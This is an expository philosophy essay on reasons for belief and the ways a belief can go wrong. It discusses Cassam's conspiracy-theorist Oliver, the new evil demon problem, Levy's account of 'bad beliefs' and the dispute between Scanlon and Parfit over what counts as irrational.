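# Mistaken or irrational: the reasons people give for their beliefs, and what their beliefs rest on

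## What are reasons for belief, and in what ways can a belief go wrong?

A reason for belief, in the most common sense, is a consideration that counts in favor of thinking something true, such as a footprint under the window, a friend's word, or a step in a proof. Such reasons are a central topic of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Ethics and the philosophy of action study a close parallel, reasons for doing things. Hume and Kant wrote about Reason as a faculty of the mind. Over the past sixty years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers have turned from that faculty to the particular considerations that guide people or justify what they do.

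Much of the difficulty comes from an ambiguity in the question "Why do you believe that?" Someone who asks it may want a defense of the belief or an explanation of how the other person came to hold it, and the two answers can be quite different.

In *Vice Epistemology*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2016) invents a character, Oliver, whose reasons for a belief do seem to differ from what the belief rests on. Oliver spends much of his spare time reading about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and regards himself as something of an expert. He believes that the Twin Towers were brought down by explosives that government agents had planted in advance, not by the aircraft impacts and fires. When asked why, he readily answers that it is physically impossible for aircraft impacts to have brought the towers down, that an article he read on a conspiracy website proves this, and that there were explosive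 residues in the debris. In an earlier draft chapter, *Predictably Irrational?*, Cassam has him add that witnesses heard explosions just before each tower collapsed.

*The premise* is the claim that aircraft could not have brought the towers down and that witnesses heard explosions, and *the conclusion* is the claim that planted explosives brought them down.

The evidence is strongly against the premise. Aircraft could bring the towers down, and did; a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, refuted the claim that this was impossible. The debris contained no explosive residues, and the evidence that al-Qaeda planned and carried out the attacks is overwhelming. Oliver has heard the official account, but he replies, "They would say that, wouldn't they?" and gives the websites far more weight than the engineers.

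Someone who really knew that aircraft could not have caused the collapse, and that there were explosions right before it, would have decent grounds for suspecting a demolition. *Predictably Irrational?* finds no fault with this step from premise to conclusion. But the premise has no bearing on who planted the explosives, so Oliver's belief that government agents did it must rest on something else. Cassam criticizes Oliver's account as "baseless and false", which is different from its being inconsistent.

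### Three kinds of reason

Belief is one of the mental states that philosophers call attitudes. An attitude has a content, such as what one believes (*that it will rain*), intends (*to phone home*) or fears (*the spider in the bath*). Hunger is not an attitude in this sense. It makes little sense to ask a hungry person for considerations that support being hungry, and hunger cannot be irrational, though it may be surprising straight after a large meal.

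The word "belief" can mean either what someone believes or their believing it. Two people can share the belief that the government will win the next election, one after studying the polls and the other after consulting a horoscope. They believe the same proposition, so either both are right or both are wrong about the election. If something is wrong with only the second person's belief, it must be her believing it, given her evidence and her other beliefs.

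The word "reason" is ambiguous too. Logins (2022), in *Stage Setting*, distinguishes three uses, and ordinary grammar is a rough guide to which one is meant.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favor of an attitude or an action, typically expressed as "a reason to". If John's car is parked in front of Mara's house, that is a reason to believe that John is at Mara's, whether or not anyone notices the car. A review in The New York Review of Books of T. M. Scanlon's *Being Realistic about Reasons* makes the same point with the example of a driver who will hit a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel. That fact is a reason for him to turn it even if he never does. Normative reasons for belief are mostly matters of evidence and logic.

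Normative reasons can also be outweighed. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but it may also embarrass someone at the table, which is a reason not to. Which reason is stronger depends on how funny and how embarrassing the joke is. Reasons for belief work in much the same way. If John lent his car to his sister this morning, the fact that it is outside Mara's house is very little reason to believe he is there.

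A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone in fact believes or acts. It is what she goes on, from her own point of view, and we call it "her reason for" the belief or action. Mara thinks that Zoe will come, and her reason for thinking so is that Zoe said she would. The label is a little unfortunate, since people don't usually need a motive to believe things. Scanlon, a moral philosopher whose work on reasons much of this literature draws on, prefers "operative reason".

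An *explanatory reason*, or "reason why", is any fact that explains why someone has an attitude. For example, the reason why a woman believes in God may be that she grew up in a religious household. She might never offer her upbringing in support of her belief, and she might well resent somebody else bringing it up.

These labels describe different roles, and one consideration can play several at once. The fact that Zoe said she would come supports Mara's belief, is what Mara bases it on, and helps explain why Mara holds it. Jonathan Dancy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that calling a reason "motivating" or "normative" only specifies which role we are discussing.

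However, a good reason for doing something isn't always the reason someone does it. Suppose that a tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity in children. That is a reason for a finance minister to introduce the tax, and it may also be her reason for introducing it. But a corrupt minister could introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but she wouldn't be acting on it.

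Motivating and explanatory reasons are harder to distinguish, and Logins leaves open how sharply to separate them. In one of his examples, a member of a hiring panel chooses candidate A on the grounds that A has all the skills the job requires. Candidate B has the same skills, but a bias against B that the panel member does not know she has decides the choice. Arguably, A's skills do not explain why she chose A over B, even though they are what she had in mind. One could reply that the skills explain why she considered A at all, and the bias explains only why she preferred A to B. Still, the example casts doubt on the assumption that the considerations on which people base their beliefs must also explain why they hold them.

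Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, because they think only what is true can favor anything. Half of Oliver's premise, that aircraft could not have brought down the towers, is false, so it gives his conclusion no support. The other half is that witnesses heard loud bangs. If they did, that fact, taken alone, might support his conclusion a little, but burning skyscrapers make a lot of noise, and the rest of the evidence far outweighs any such support.

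Some philosophers would add that Oliver has a "subjective" reason, a false belief that might still make his response reasonable. Maria Alvarez rejects the parallel view about action, on which some reasons are facts and others are false beliefs. She holds that reasons for acting are facts, and she thinks that much of her case also applies to reasons for believing. On either view, Oliver treats the claim of impossibility as evidence for the conclusion when it is not.

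### Four faults

A belief can go wrong in at least four separate ways, and it is useful to distinguish them. People who hear about Oliver tend to say "he's crazy," which could refer to any of them.

The simplest way a belief can go wrong is by being *false*. Suppose Zoe has kept every promise she ever made to Mara, but this time her train breaks down and she never arrives. Mara's belief was false, but it is hard to fault her for anything else. She had good evidence, she weighed it sensibly, and her belief agreed with her own view of what the evidence showed.

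Cassam extends this from one belief to a whole life of inquiry, using an example developed from a thought experiment by James Montmarquet. An evil demon has arranged the world so that bad thinking habits are the best route to the truth. Galileo, who is careful and thorough, keeps getting things wrong. His lazy and closed-minded brother Schmalileo disregards strong evidence against his beliefs, which generally turn out to be true. Few people would conclude that laziness had become a virtue. Cassam holds that neither brother has knowledge, because Galileo's beliefs are false and Schmalileo's are unjustified.

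A belief can also be *unsupported by the evidence*. The journalist Louis Heren once suggested that when a politician tells you something in confidence, you should first ask why he is lying to you. If Heren had spent years watching politicians lie, his suspicion rested on experience. Someone with no such experience who simply can't stand politicians might decide that a minister on television is lying, and happen to be right. His belief would be true, but he would have no evidence for it, and Cassam denies that he would *know* the minister is lying.

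A belief can also lose its support after it has formed. In *Predictably Irrational?* a woman called Karen believes, because of some test results, that she has an aptitude for science and music but not for history and philosophy. She then learns that there was a mix-up and she had been looking at the wrong results. She keeps the belief because she has forgotten that those results were her only basis for it. She may in fact be good at science, but she no longer has any evidence that she is.

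A person can also be *careless* in reaching a belief. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that springs to mind is ten cents. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Anyone who settles on ten cents without checking has been careless, and their belief is also false and inconsistent with the stated prices.

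Those three faults often occur together, as they do here, but carelessness can also occur on its own. A doctor might glance at the top line of a page of blood results and decide that the patient is anemic. If the lines she skipped also point to anemia, and the patient is anemic, then her belief is true and the results support it. She was still careless, and the same habit could seriously harm another patient.

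The remaining fault is *conflict with one's own judgment*. Attitudes other than belief can have it too, as when you know you have no reason to fear the spider in the bath but are afraid of it anyway. In the case of belief, a woman whose brother has disappeared at sea might go through everything the coastguard found, judge that it settles the matter, and think she ought to stop believing he is alive, but be unable to stop. She is convinced, not just hopeful, that he will be home by spring, and she makes her plans accordingly. Scanlon reserves the word "irrational", in its clearest sense, for such clashes between a person's attitudes and their own judgment of the reasons for them.

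If the brother is alive, stranded somewhere without a radio, the woman's belief has been true all along. The clash remains, because she still believes something she thinks she should not believe. Mara's belief, by contrast, is false but consistent with everything else she thinks.

This can happen because the truth of a belief usually depends on things outside the believer's mind, such as trains, ministers and shipwrecks, while a conflict with one's own judgment is between two things inside it. Knowing whether a belief is true therefore doesn't settle whether it conflicts with the believer's judgment, or vice versa. In practice, though, a false belief is often a hint that something went wrong in how it was formed, which is probably why people move so quickly from "that's false" to "he's irrational".

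Oliver's conclusion is false, and the evidence is heavily against it. Whether he is also *irrational* depends partly on how he regards his own reasons and partly on whether the term should cover anything besides a conflict with one's own judgment.

It also leaves open whether the reasons he cites *explain* his belief. Cassam thinks that anyone who has listened to Oliver's reasons will still feel that something is missing, and proposes to explain the belief by Oliver's intellectual character, an explanation Oliver himself would hardly accept. Deciding whether a belief is irrational would not settle what explains it. A person can be entirely consistent and still be mistaken about what keeps a belief in place, and the woman waiting for her brother might know exactly why she believes he is alive and be unable to stop believing it.

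## When is a false belief rationally held?

Mara's belief that Zoe would come was false, but she had good evidence for it, because Zoe had promised. Like most evidence, the promise made the belief likely to be true without guaranteeing it. People who rely on such evidence will sometimes form false beliefs, however well they reason.

We can calculate how often a positive result on a medical test is right. Suppose half of the people who take the test have the condition, and the result is right 95% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. If 2,000 people take it, about 950 of the 1,000 who have the condition will test positive, and so will about 50 of the 1,000 who don't. That makes about 1,000 positive results, of which about 950 are right. As a formula, the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05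 × 0.5), which is 0.95.

If 100 people who know these figures test positive and conclude that they have the condition, about five of them will be wrong. Those five have the same evidence as the other 95 and reasoned from it in the same way, and they could not have known from it that they were wrong. It is therefore hard to see how the five could be irrational if the other 95 are rational.

One might object that nobody in the group should believe outright that she has the condition, only that she very probably does. That may be sensible advice for someone waiting for a second test, but it would be hard to live by as a general rule, because much of our everyday evidence is no better. People believe that the 8:15 train will run, and that the milk in the fridge is still good, on grounds that are probably weaker.

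For a false belief to be rational, the evidence has to be as strong as the believer takes it to be. Suppose a test is right for 95% of people who have a condition and 95% of people who don't. If only one in a hundred of the people who take it have the condition, then out of 10,000 people, 95 get a correct positive result and 495 get a false one, so someone who tests positive is only about 16% likely to have the condition. Someone who knew this and still treated a positive result as near proof would be reasoning badly, and her belief would probably be false as well.

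### Lois and the fish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) retells a case from the philosopher John Broome. A woman called Lois has a piece of fish in front of her and doesn't know that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational if she eats it. Her belief that the fish is safe is false, but it doesn't seem irrational either. It would be irrational if the fish had smelled odd and she had ignored the smell.

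The case supports an argument that being rational can't be a matter of responding correctly to one's reasons. If a waiter swaps the fish for a clean one while Lois is looking out of the window, she no longer has a decisive reason to leave it on the plate, but nothing in her mind has changed. If whether someone is rational depends only on what is in her mind, then Lois is exactly as rational after the swap as she was before, even though her reasons have changed.

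Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord would dispute the last step. They think rationality does require responding to reasons, but only to those that a person's evidence makes available to her. Lois has no evidence of salmonella, so rationality doesn't require her to respond to it. The available reasons may also depend only on her mind, and if they do, Broome's premise gives no ground for rejecting their view.

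Broome and his critics disagree about whether rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together or also that the person respond well to evidence (see the next section). On either view, Lois can be wrong about the fish and still be rational.

### The new evil demon

Lois and the people with false positives were each wrong about one thing, but in 1983 Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen asked about someone who is wrong about nearly everything around her. Descartes had imagined a demon who feeds someone false experiences to ask how any of us can know what the world is like. Lehrer and Cohen instead assumed that we do know a good deal about the world, and asked what we should think of the demon's victim. Cohen developed the problem in a paper of his own in 1984.

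Peter Graham gives a modern version of the evil demon story in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma is walking around a park, seeing trees and people and forming true beliefs about them. Vicki is her exact psychological duplicate, but she is floating in a vat of nutrients while a computer gives her the same experiences as Norma. Vicki believes she is in a park, but she is wrong about that and almost everything else in her surroundings, and she has no way of finding out.

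Most people who consider the case think that Vicki's beliefs are just as justified as Norma's. This is a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Vicki's processes almost never do, so if her beliefs are justified, reliability isn't necessary for justification. Cohen argued that someone whose belief fits the available evidence "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*).

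As Egeland (2018) explains in *The demon that makes us go mental*, philosophers known as internalists often use the case to argue more generally that justification depends only on a person's "non-factive" mental states, those she could be in whatever the world around her was like. Seeming to see a tree is such a state, but actually seeing one isn't, because that requires a tree to be there.

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham calls this the "heroic" response and names Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons among its defenders. They think the point of justification is to lead to truth and knowledge, and that Vicki's beliefs never had a chance of being true. But they usually grant that she is *rational* to believe what she does. They use this to explain why people want to call her beliefs justified, since many writers use "rational" and "justified" interchangeably.

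### Justified, or only excused?

Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn deny it on different grounds. According to Graham, they hold that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. A person can't know something false, so on their view no false belief is justified. Vicki's belief that she is in a park is therefore unjustified, and so are the beliefs of the five people whose test results were wrong. None of these people is to blame for what they believe, but Williamson and Littlejohn think internalists have confused being blameless with being justified.

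We often make this distinction about actions. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle, she has done something she shouldn't have, but we excuse her because she had no way of knowing.

Robert Audi replies that the demon's victim seems to have more than an excuse for her beliefs. Someone brainwashed into a belief might be blameless for it, but Vicki takes her experience at face value and has no reason to distrust it, which is what we would want her to do. Alvin Goldman, the leading reliabilist, had proposed calling the victim's beliefs "weakly" justified, meaning that they are blameless but come from an unreliable process. Laurence BonJour made a related objection to this proposal: intuitively, the victim seemed *at least as justified* as we are.

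Williamson and Littlejohn could concede some of this. Some excuses are better than others, and Vicki's is a very good one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we would excuse a competent adult for an unjustified belief only if we thought she had reached it rationally. If that is right, Vicki's excuse depends on the claim that she is rational, so the two don't compete.

So this is a dispute about justification. It would become a dispute about rationality only for someone who thinks, as Harold Langsam does, that a justified belief is simply a belief held rationally. Anyone who combined that with Williamson's view would have to call Vicki irrational for thinking that she has hands, and few philosophers want to say that. If she were irrational, we should be able to say where her reasoning goes wrong, but she reasons exactly as Norma does.

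Williamson's view of evidence is a greater threat to the idea that Vicki and Norma are equally rational. He holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. Norma knows that there is a tree in front of her, whereas Vicki knows at most that there seems to be one. If he is right, their evidence differs, so nobody can argue that they are equally rational *because* their evidence is the same. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) offers a possible answer by arguing that radically different things can play the role of evidence. Perhaps Norma's evidence is the tree and Vicki's is how things look to her, and each responds equally well to the evidence she has.

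The medical test avoids this difficulty. All 100 people know how accurate the test is, how common the condition is, and what their own result was. Even on Williamson's view of evidence, the five who are wrong have the same relevant evidence as the 95 who are right. The case for rational false belief therefore doesn't depend on how we judge people in vats.

### Trusting the wrong people

Unlike Vicki, who can't find out that she is wrong, most people who reject the science of climate change or vaccines could easily find out what scientists think, and many already know. Neil Levy (2022) calls such beliefs "bad beliefs" in *Bad Beliefs*. A bad belief conflicts with what the relevant experts think, and someone holds it even though the evidence, or the fact that the experts disagree with it, is widely available. Levy argues that bad beliefs typically come from "genuinely and wholly rational processes".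 He compares the people who hold them to a tourist who correctly reads a map from the tourist office, with no reason to suspect it, but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

According to Levy, the map corresponds to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of one's evidence, sources or reasoning. He uses the term broadly to include what other people believe and whom they trust. Hardly anyone can assess climate models for herself, so people on both sides of the issue rely on others, and Levy thinks they do so in much the same way. Some have simply ended up relying on unreliable people.

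He first argues that a lack of information is not the main problem. People who do well on a test of basic scientific knowledge are generally more likely to have accurate beliefs about things like electrons and the atmosphere. Among American liberals, those who do well are also more likely to accept climate science, but this correlation does not hold on the political right. Similarly, among more religious people, knowing how natural selection works doesn't predict accepting evolution.

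Levy then discusses experiments on how people respond to the source of a proposal. In one, Israeli Jews read a real Israeli draft of a peace plan, and liked it less if they were told it came from Palestinian representatives. In another, people on the American right were 15% more likely to support liberal policies if they heard that Donald Trump endorsed them. In effect, people seem to be asking themselves what others like them believe.

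Levy's chapter *Culturing Belief* (2022) adds a historical example that supports deference. In the 19th century the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food while crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers then tried to make their own, but they didn't know that the Yandruwandha roasted the seeds before grinding them, which removes toxins. The only member of the party who survived was the one who accepted more help from the Yandruwandha. Copying a whole procedure without understanding it can be much safer than working out one's own version.

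These findings support the claim that people rely heavily on others and often benefit from doing so. They don't establish that it is *rational* to rely on one's own political side in particular. A voter might treat Trump's endorsement as evidence that a policy is good, or might just want to be loyal, and the experiment would have the same result in either case. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) says that the material on cultural evolution isn't essential. He argues mainly on conceptual grounds that the word of apparently credible people is evidence and that it is rational to respond to it.

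### Worsnip's objections

In a review of Levy's *Bad Beliefs*, Alex Worsnip agrees that nobody can check all of science alone. His main objection is that Levy needs to explain why it is rational to trust one's own community over everyone else. Climate change deniers know that many people disagree with them. If they had grown up in a different family or gone to a different school, the people "like them" would have believed something else. Where someone grows up has no bearing on who is reliable.

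Levy answers in the book that people who don't share my values may try to exploit me. Worsnip points out that people on my own side may exploit me too, and that an honest person can still be badly misinformed. Worsnip seems right, since shared values might give me some reason to think a neighbor isn't lying about the climate, but they don't make him any better informed about it.

Worsnip also thinks Levy's defense would support the wrong attitude. If a layperson can't tell which of two groups of apparent experts to believe, the reasonable thing is to suspend judgment. That might excuse someone for not accepting the scientific consensus, but a denier goes further and believes the consensus is false.

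A third objection is about the evidence deniers already have. Levy has argued that they are mostly no worse informed than anyone else, so he can't defend them by saying they never came across the evidence against their beliefs. He has to say that they have it and are still responding to it properly. Worsnip adds that many of these beliefs look like the result of motivated reasoning, in which people find ways to reach the conclusion they want, and that Levy dismisses this possibility too quickly.

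Simpson and Handfield (2025) argue in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* that Levy's example of colonial explorers counts against his own view. The explorers relied on other people's knowledge all the time, for instance about navigation. They got into trouble because they wouldn't rely on people outside their own group, and Levy seems to be defending the same habit in climate change deniers.

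In *Response to Commentators*, Levy describes an ordinary conservative whose friends, news sources and politicians all dismiss climate change. He argues that her deference is not uncritical, because she has good reason to think that the politicians and journalists have heard from real experts, and she would become less confident if people she trusted began to disagree. He accepts that the same reasoning can make extreme ideologies, including white supremacy, subjectively rational for many people who grow up surrounded by them.

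Levy's reply helps with people who hear only one side, or who have good reason to think the other side is incompetent or dishonest. It is less convincing for someone who knows what most climate scientists think and discounts it only because her friends discount it too. Levy would say that her beliefs about who is reliable are false but blameless. But whether they are blameless depends on how she came to have them, and her friends' agreement isn't enough to show that they are.

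### How far would this cover Oliver?

Oliver, who thinks that government agents blew up the Twin Towers, certainly has a bad belief in Levy's sense. Levy's defense could help him in one respect, because it is sensible to ask whether a source has an interest in misleading you, as Oliver does when he says "They would say that, wouldn't they?" If the government is a suspect, a report from a government agency is not the best evidence of its innocence. But Worsnip's point about suspending judgment applies. Distrusting the report would give Oliver a reason to set it aside and look for other engineers, but no reason to believe that there were explosives in the building.

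Oliver's reasons for trusting the websites are much weaker. Levy calls the testimony of conspiracy theorists "laughably thin", because they usually lack expertise and their evidence does little to support their claims. He also says that laypeople should be very slow to conclude that experts have made a mistake, and should never do so without help from someone with expertise. Oliver thinks he is something of an expert himself because of what he has read in his spare time.

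When asked how rational people could believe such things, Levy usually answers that they often don't. Shortly after Trump's inauguration, researchers showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and Barack Obama's, and asked which was larger. Among Trump voters, 15% picked the photograph of Trump's crowd, which was plainly smaller, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Levy takes this as a sign that some people say false things in surveys to show support for their side. That may well be true of many people who claim to believe in conspiracies, but it can't show that Oliver is rational, because in Cassam's story he really does believe in one.

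Levy's account would fit a different Oliver much better. Suppose he had grown up in a town where his parents, his physics teacher and the local newspaper all said that explosives brought the towers down. The only engineer he had ever met agreed, and he had heard of the official account only as something dishonest people repeat. This Oliver would be a lot like the tourist with the tampered map, and it would be harsh to call him irrational. Cassam tells us nothing like this about the original Oliver, who knows the official account and prefers the websites mainly because he doesn't trust the people who gave it.

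## What is irrationality in the strict sense, and is that sense too narrow?

Cassam does not think even the original Oliver is irrational, though he calls Oliver's belief foolish and stupid. He relies on a definition from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), under which a belief is irrational only if it conflicts with the believer's own judgment. Oliver's belief agrees with his judgment, however terrible that judgment may be.

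Many philosophers think this is too lenient on Oliver. Some of them accept that Scanlon has described a real fault, but deny that it is the only kind of irrationality.

### From judgment to irrationality

Scanlon begins with the states of mind for which it makes sense to ask someone's reasons, which he calls *judgment-sensitive attitudes*. An ideally rational person would form such an attitude whenever she judged that there were sufficient reasons for it, and would lose it when she judged that reasons of the appropriate kind did not support it. Belief, fear, admiration and respect fit this definition. If she admired a surgeon for his results and then decided that he had faked them, she would stop admiring him. Hunger does not fit, because no judgment would make it go away.

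The phrase "of the appropriate kind" is there because some reasons for wanting an attitude do not support it. If a billionaire offered you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, you would have an excellent reason to want the belief but no evidence that it was true.

Scanlon calls a creature rational if it can recognize reasons, assess them and be moved by them. When such a creature judges that the reasons it knows of count decisively against an attitude, it generally does not form that attitude, or gives it up. It is irrational when it has the attitude despite this judgment. So a creature must be rational in general to be irrational on a particular occasion. A baby who screams at the sight of the bath is not irrational in this sense, because she has made no judgment about baths that conflicts with her fear.

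Having an irrational attitude doesn't make someone an irrational person. In *Predictably Irrational?* Cassam says that calling a person irrational implies a general breakdown, in which their judgments no longer guide their attitudes as they normally would. Someone who is sensible about everything except spiders hasn't had such a breakdown.

Scanlon writes that irrationality in the clearest sense occurs when a person's attitudes "fail to conform to his ...". One of his examples is a person who judges that there is an overwhelmingly good reason to do something but does not intend to do it, or intends to but does not act. Another is a person who continues to believe something despite judging that there is good reason to reject it.

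In his sense of "believe", a person who believes something regards it with conviction and uses it as a premise in further reasoning. The woman whose brother disappeared at sea is convinced that he is alive. She reasons that he will need somewhere to live in the spring, so she keeps paying the rent on his flat. Another sister might keep imagining him at the door, and even feel for a moment that he was there, but have given up the flat and arranged a memorial service. She has a persistent thought that he is alive, but she doesn't believe it.

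The clash is direct because relying on a claim as a premise means treating it as established, which commits a person to thinking that there is enough reason to accept it. The woman paying the rent thinks that there isn't enough reason, so, in Scanlon's terms, she rejects the judgment that her belief requires.

Adams (2001) describes rationality in this strict sense as "a certain sort of consistency". The woman is inconsistent in this sense because she relies on the claim that her brother is alive while judging that she should not rely on it. This differs from the inconsistency that logicians study, and her beliefs might contain no logical contradiction at all. "My brother is alive" and "the evidence shows that he drowned" could both be true, because evidence can be misleading.

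### How strong must the judgment be?

Scanlon's wording leaves it unclear how strongly a person has to judge against her own belief to count as irrational for keeping it. On one page he writes of reasons that "count decisively against" an attitude. On the next he describes someone who keeps a belief although she judges there to be "a good reason for rejecting it", and a good reason is not always decisive.

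Suppose that Mara, who is expecting Zoe, hears that Zoe has a cold. She recognizes this as a good reason to doubt that Zoe will come. But Zoe has promised to come, and she has come with a cold before, so Mara still believes that she will. Mara's belief is not irrational. If recognizing a good reason against a belief were enough to make it irrational, almost everyone with an opinion on a difficult question would be irrational, especially the people who had looked hardest at the other side.

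So the clash arises only if the person judges that the reasons, taken together, count decisively against the belief. Scanlon may have had this in mind, if by "a good reason for rejecting it" he meant a reason good enough to justify rejecting the belief.

Cassam's paraphrase is looser. He says that it isn't irrational to believe that the ball costs ten cents as long as this doesn't conflict with "what you take yourself to have good reason to believe". But people often have good reason to believe each of two incompatible things. A juror may have good reason to believe that the defendant was at the scene, because a witness saw him, and also that he was at home, because his phone was there. Whichever she believes will conflict with something she has good reason to believe. Cassam's verdicts on his own examples still hold if we read him as requiring a decisive judgment, because none of them depends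 on a reason that something else outweighs.

You can have a decisive reason to give up a belief without having evidence that it is false. Suppose you think a new neighbor is Portuguese, and then discover that whoever told you so was talking about someone else. You have learned nothing to suggest that your neighbor isn't Portuguese. But if you see that you now have no grounds for thinking he is, it would be irrational to remain convinced.

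Weaker reasons still have some effect on a rational person. Scanlon also says that irrationality occurs when someone "recognizes something as a reason but fails to be affected by it" in a relevant way. If Mara agreed that the cold made Zoe less likely to come but stayed just as confident, her confidence would be out of line with her judgment, even though her belief would not be.

### Cassam's verdicts

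Cassam's clearest case is the fear of a spider you know is harmless, which he counts as irrational. One might object that a fear that ignores your judgment is not judgment-sensitive, and so should be neither rational nor irrational, like hunger. Cassam answers that Scanlon's definition of judgment-sensitivity applies to kinds of attitude. Fear is a kind that should respond to judgment, since an ideally rational person would stop fearing the spider once she judged it harmless, and it makes sense to ask you why you are afraid of it. Your fear is irrational because it persists even though you judge the spider harmless.

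The bat-and-ball problem is different. Someone who says that the ball costs ten cents is wrong, and we can criticize him for being hasty, but he is not aware of any reason to reject his answer. Cassam thinks that even if the person were going to be shot for getting it wrong, blurting out the first number that came to mind would be extremely foolish but not strictly irrational. His belief would be irrational if a friend took him through the sum and he agreed with it but was still convinced that the ball cost ten cents.

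Karen knows about the mix-up with her test results, but has forgotten that they were her only evidence that she is good at science. So she doesn't judge that anything is wrong with the belief, and it isn't irrational. Cassam holds that she is still open to rational criticism, because she ought no longer to hold the belief. He also calls the belief mistaken, which can't be quite right, since she may well be good at science. Her mistake is about how much support the belief has. If she remembered that the results were her only evidence and kept the belief anyway, she would be irrational.

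Oliver has no such lapse of memory. He thinks his premise supports his conclusion, and he can explain why he distrusts the official denials. According to Cassam, his mistake comes earlier, when he gives too much weight to the websites and too little to the engineers. That is a serious fault, but it doesn't conflict with his own judgment, because he believes he has weighed the evidence correctly.

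A small change would make Oliver irrational in the strict sense. If he thought that nobody should trust an article about collapsing buildings by someone with no training in engineering, and knew that his favorite article was one of these, his belief would fail his own standard. Whether a conspiracy theorist is irrational in this sense depends on what he thinks about his own evidence, so the strict sense doesn't excuse conspiracy theorists in general.

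The same standard excludes much of what popular books call irrational. Cassam's chapter "Predictably Irrational?" takes its title from a book by the behavioral economist Dan Ariely. In one of Ariely's examples, management students at MIT chose between three subscriptions to The Economist: the internet edition for $59, the print edition for $125, or both for $125. Nobody chose print alone, and 84% chose both. When print alone was not on the list, only 32% chose both, and 68% chose the internet edition. The option that nobody wanted made a large difference to what the students chose, but none of them chose a subscription that she thought she had decisive reason not to choose, so by Scanlon's standard none of them was irrational. A better example of irrationality in this sense would be someone on a diet who orders the chocolate dessert while thinking that she shouldn't.

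### Parfit and the man in the garage

Derek Parfit objected in *On What Matters* (2011) that Scanlon's sense covers only people who fail to respond to what they themselves believe to be reasons. He thought the word also applies to people who fail to respond to reasons they do not acknowledge. On his account, our beliefs are irrational when we fail to respond to "clear and strongly decisive" reasons not to have them. Calling someone irrational is strong criticism, like calling them "foolish", "stupid" or "crazy".

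The word "clear" is important here. Parfit (2001) gives the example of a reason not to jump that could not have motivated him because he was unaware of it. If failing to respond to any decisive reason were irrational, Lois would be irrational for eating the contaminated fish. The objection is more plausible if it concerns reasons that a person's evidence makes plain.

In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) show how this works by varying Bernard Williams's example of a man who believes that a glass of petrol is a gin and tonic. In one version, he is in a bar. He ordered a gin and tonic, the barman brought him the glass, and the liquid looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other version, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and the liquid looks and smells like petrol, but he still believes it is a gin and tonic.

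It seems irrational for a man to drink from the glass in the garage, but not irrational for him to drink from the one in the bar. The difference must lie in his evidence, because both glasses contain petrol and he believes that both contain gin and tonic. Scanlon's definition doesn't capture this difference, since the man in the garage may have no doubts about his drink.

The man in the garage is a better case for Parfit than Oliver is, because he ignores the smell, while Oliver can at least say why he thinks the evidence against him is misleading.

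Parfit also discussed a smoker who irrationally believes that he ought to smoke. A blog post replying to him, *Inherited Irrationality* (2009), denies that consistency with the man's beliefs is enough to make smoking sensible. It then supposes that all his evidence is misleading and that smoking is good for his health. He would have a reason to smoke, but smoking would still be unwise given his evidence. Oliver's conclusion similarly fits his premise, but because the premise lacks support, so does the conclusion. If government agents had planted explosives, he would have been right, but his belief would still have been badly held.

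One of Cassam's two main replies to Parfit is that the wider sense of "irrational" blurs faults that we ought to distinguish. If the word just means "open to rational criticism", he says, then the man who says that the ball costs ten cents is irrational, which he clearly isn't. But Parfit had *strong* criticism in mind, and getting a riddle wrong doesn't make someone crazy. So one could accept both Parfit's view of the garage case and Cassam's view of the ball case.

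Cassam also replies that Parfit's account does not clearly settle whether Karen or Oliver is irrational. When Karen learns about the mix-up, she loses a reason to believe that she is good at science, and Cassam points out that this is not obviously the same as gaining a reason not to believe it. However, having no evidence for a belief seems to be a decisive reason to suspend judgment. It is less certain that this reason is clear *to her*, since she has forgotten where the belief came from. Perhaps her case is borderline, and it is not a flaw in a definition to treat it that way.

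Cassam says that Oliver doesn't just ignore the official denials but has a story about why we shouldn't trust them. Having a story doesn't seem to be enough to count as responding to them, though. A man who dismissed his doctor's diagnosis on the grounds that doctors make money from illness would have a story too, and it would be natural to say that he was failing to respond to what the doctor had told him.

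### Rejecting the rules of inference

A critic could take Parfit's objection further by imagining someone who rejects all rules of inference. He thinks nothing is a reason for or against anything, so he never judges that the reasons count decisively against one of his beliefs. Since his beliefs can't clash with such a judgment, it seems he would have to count as perfectly rational in the strict sense.

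Scanlon's account has an answer to this. Someone who never treats one thing as a reason for another can't recognize or assess reasons, so he isn't a rational creature and is no more a model of rationality than a baby is. It is also doubtful that he has any beliefs, since believing something involves using it as a premise and he draws no inferences.

A man who reasons by bad rules is a harder case. Suppose he thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Every loaf of bread he has eaten has nourished him, so he concludes that the next one will poison him and throws it away. Pointing out that his rule has always failed doesn't help, because by that rule its past failures make another failure less likely. He weighs what he takes to be reasons and acts on the result, and his attitudes need not conflict with one another.

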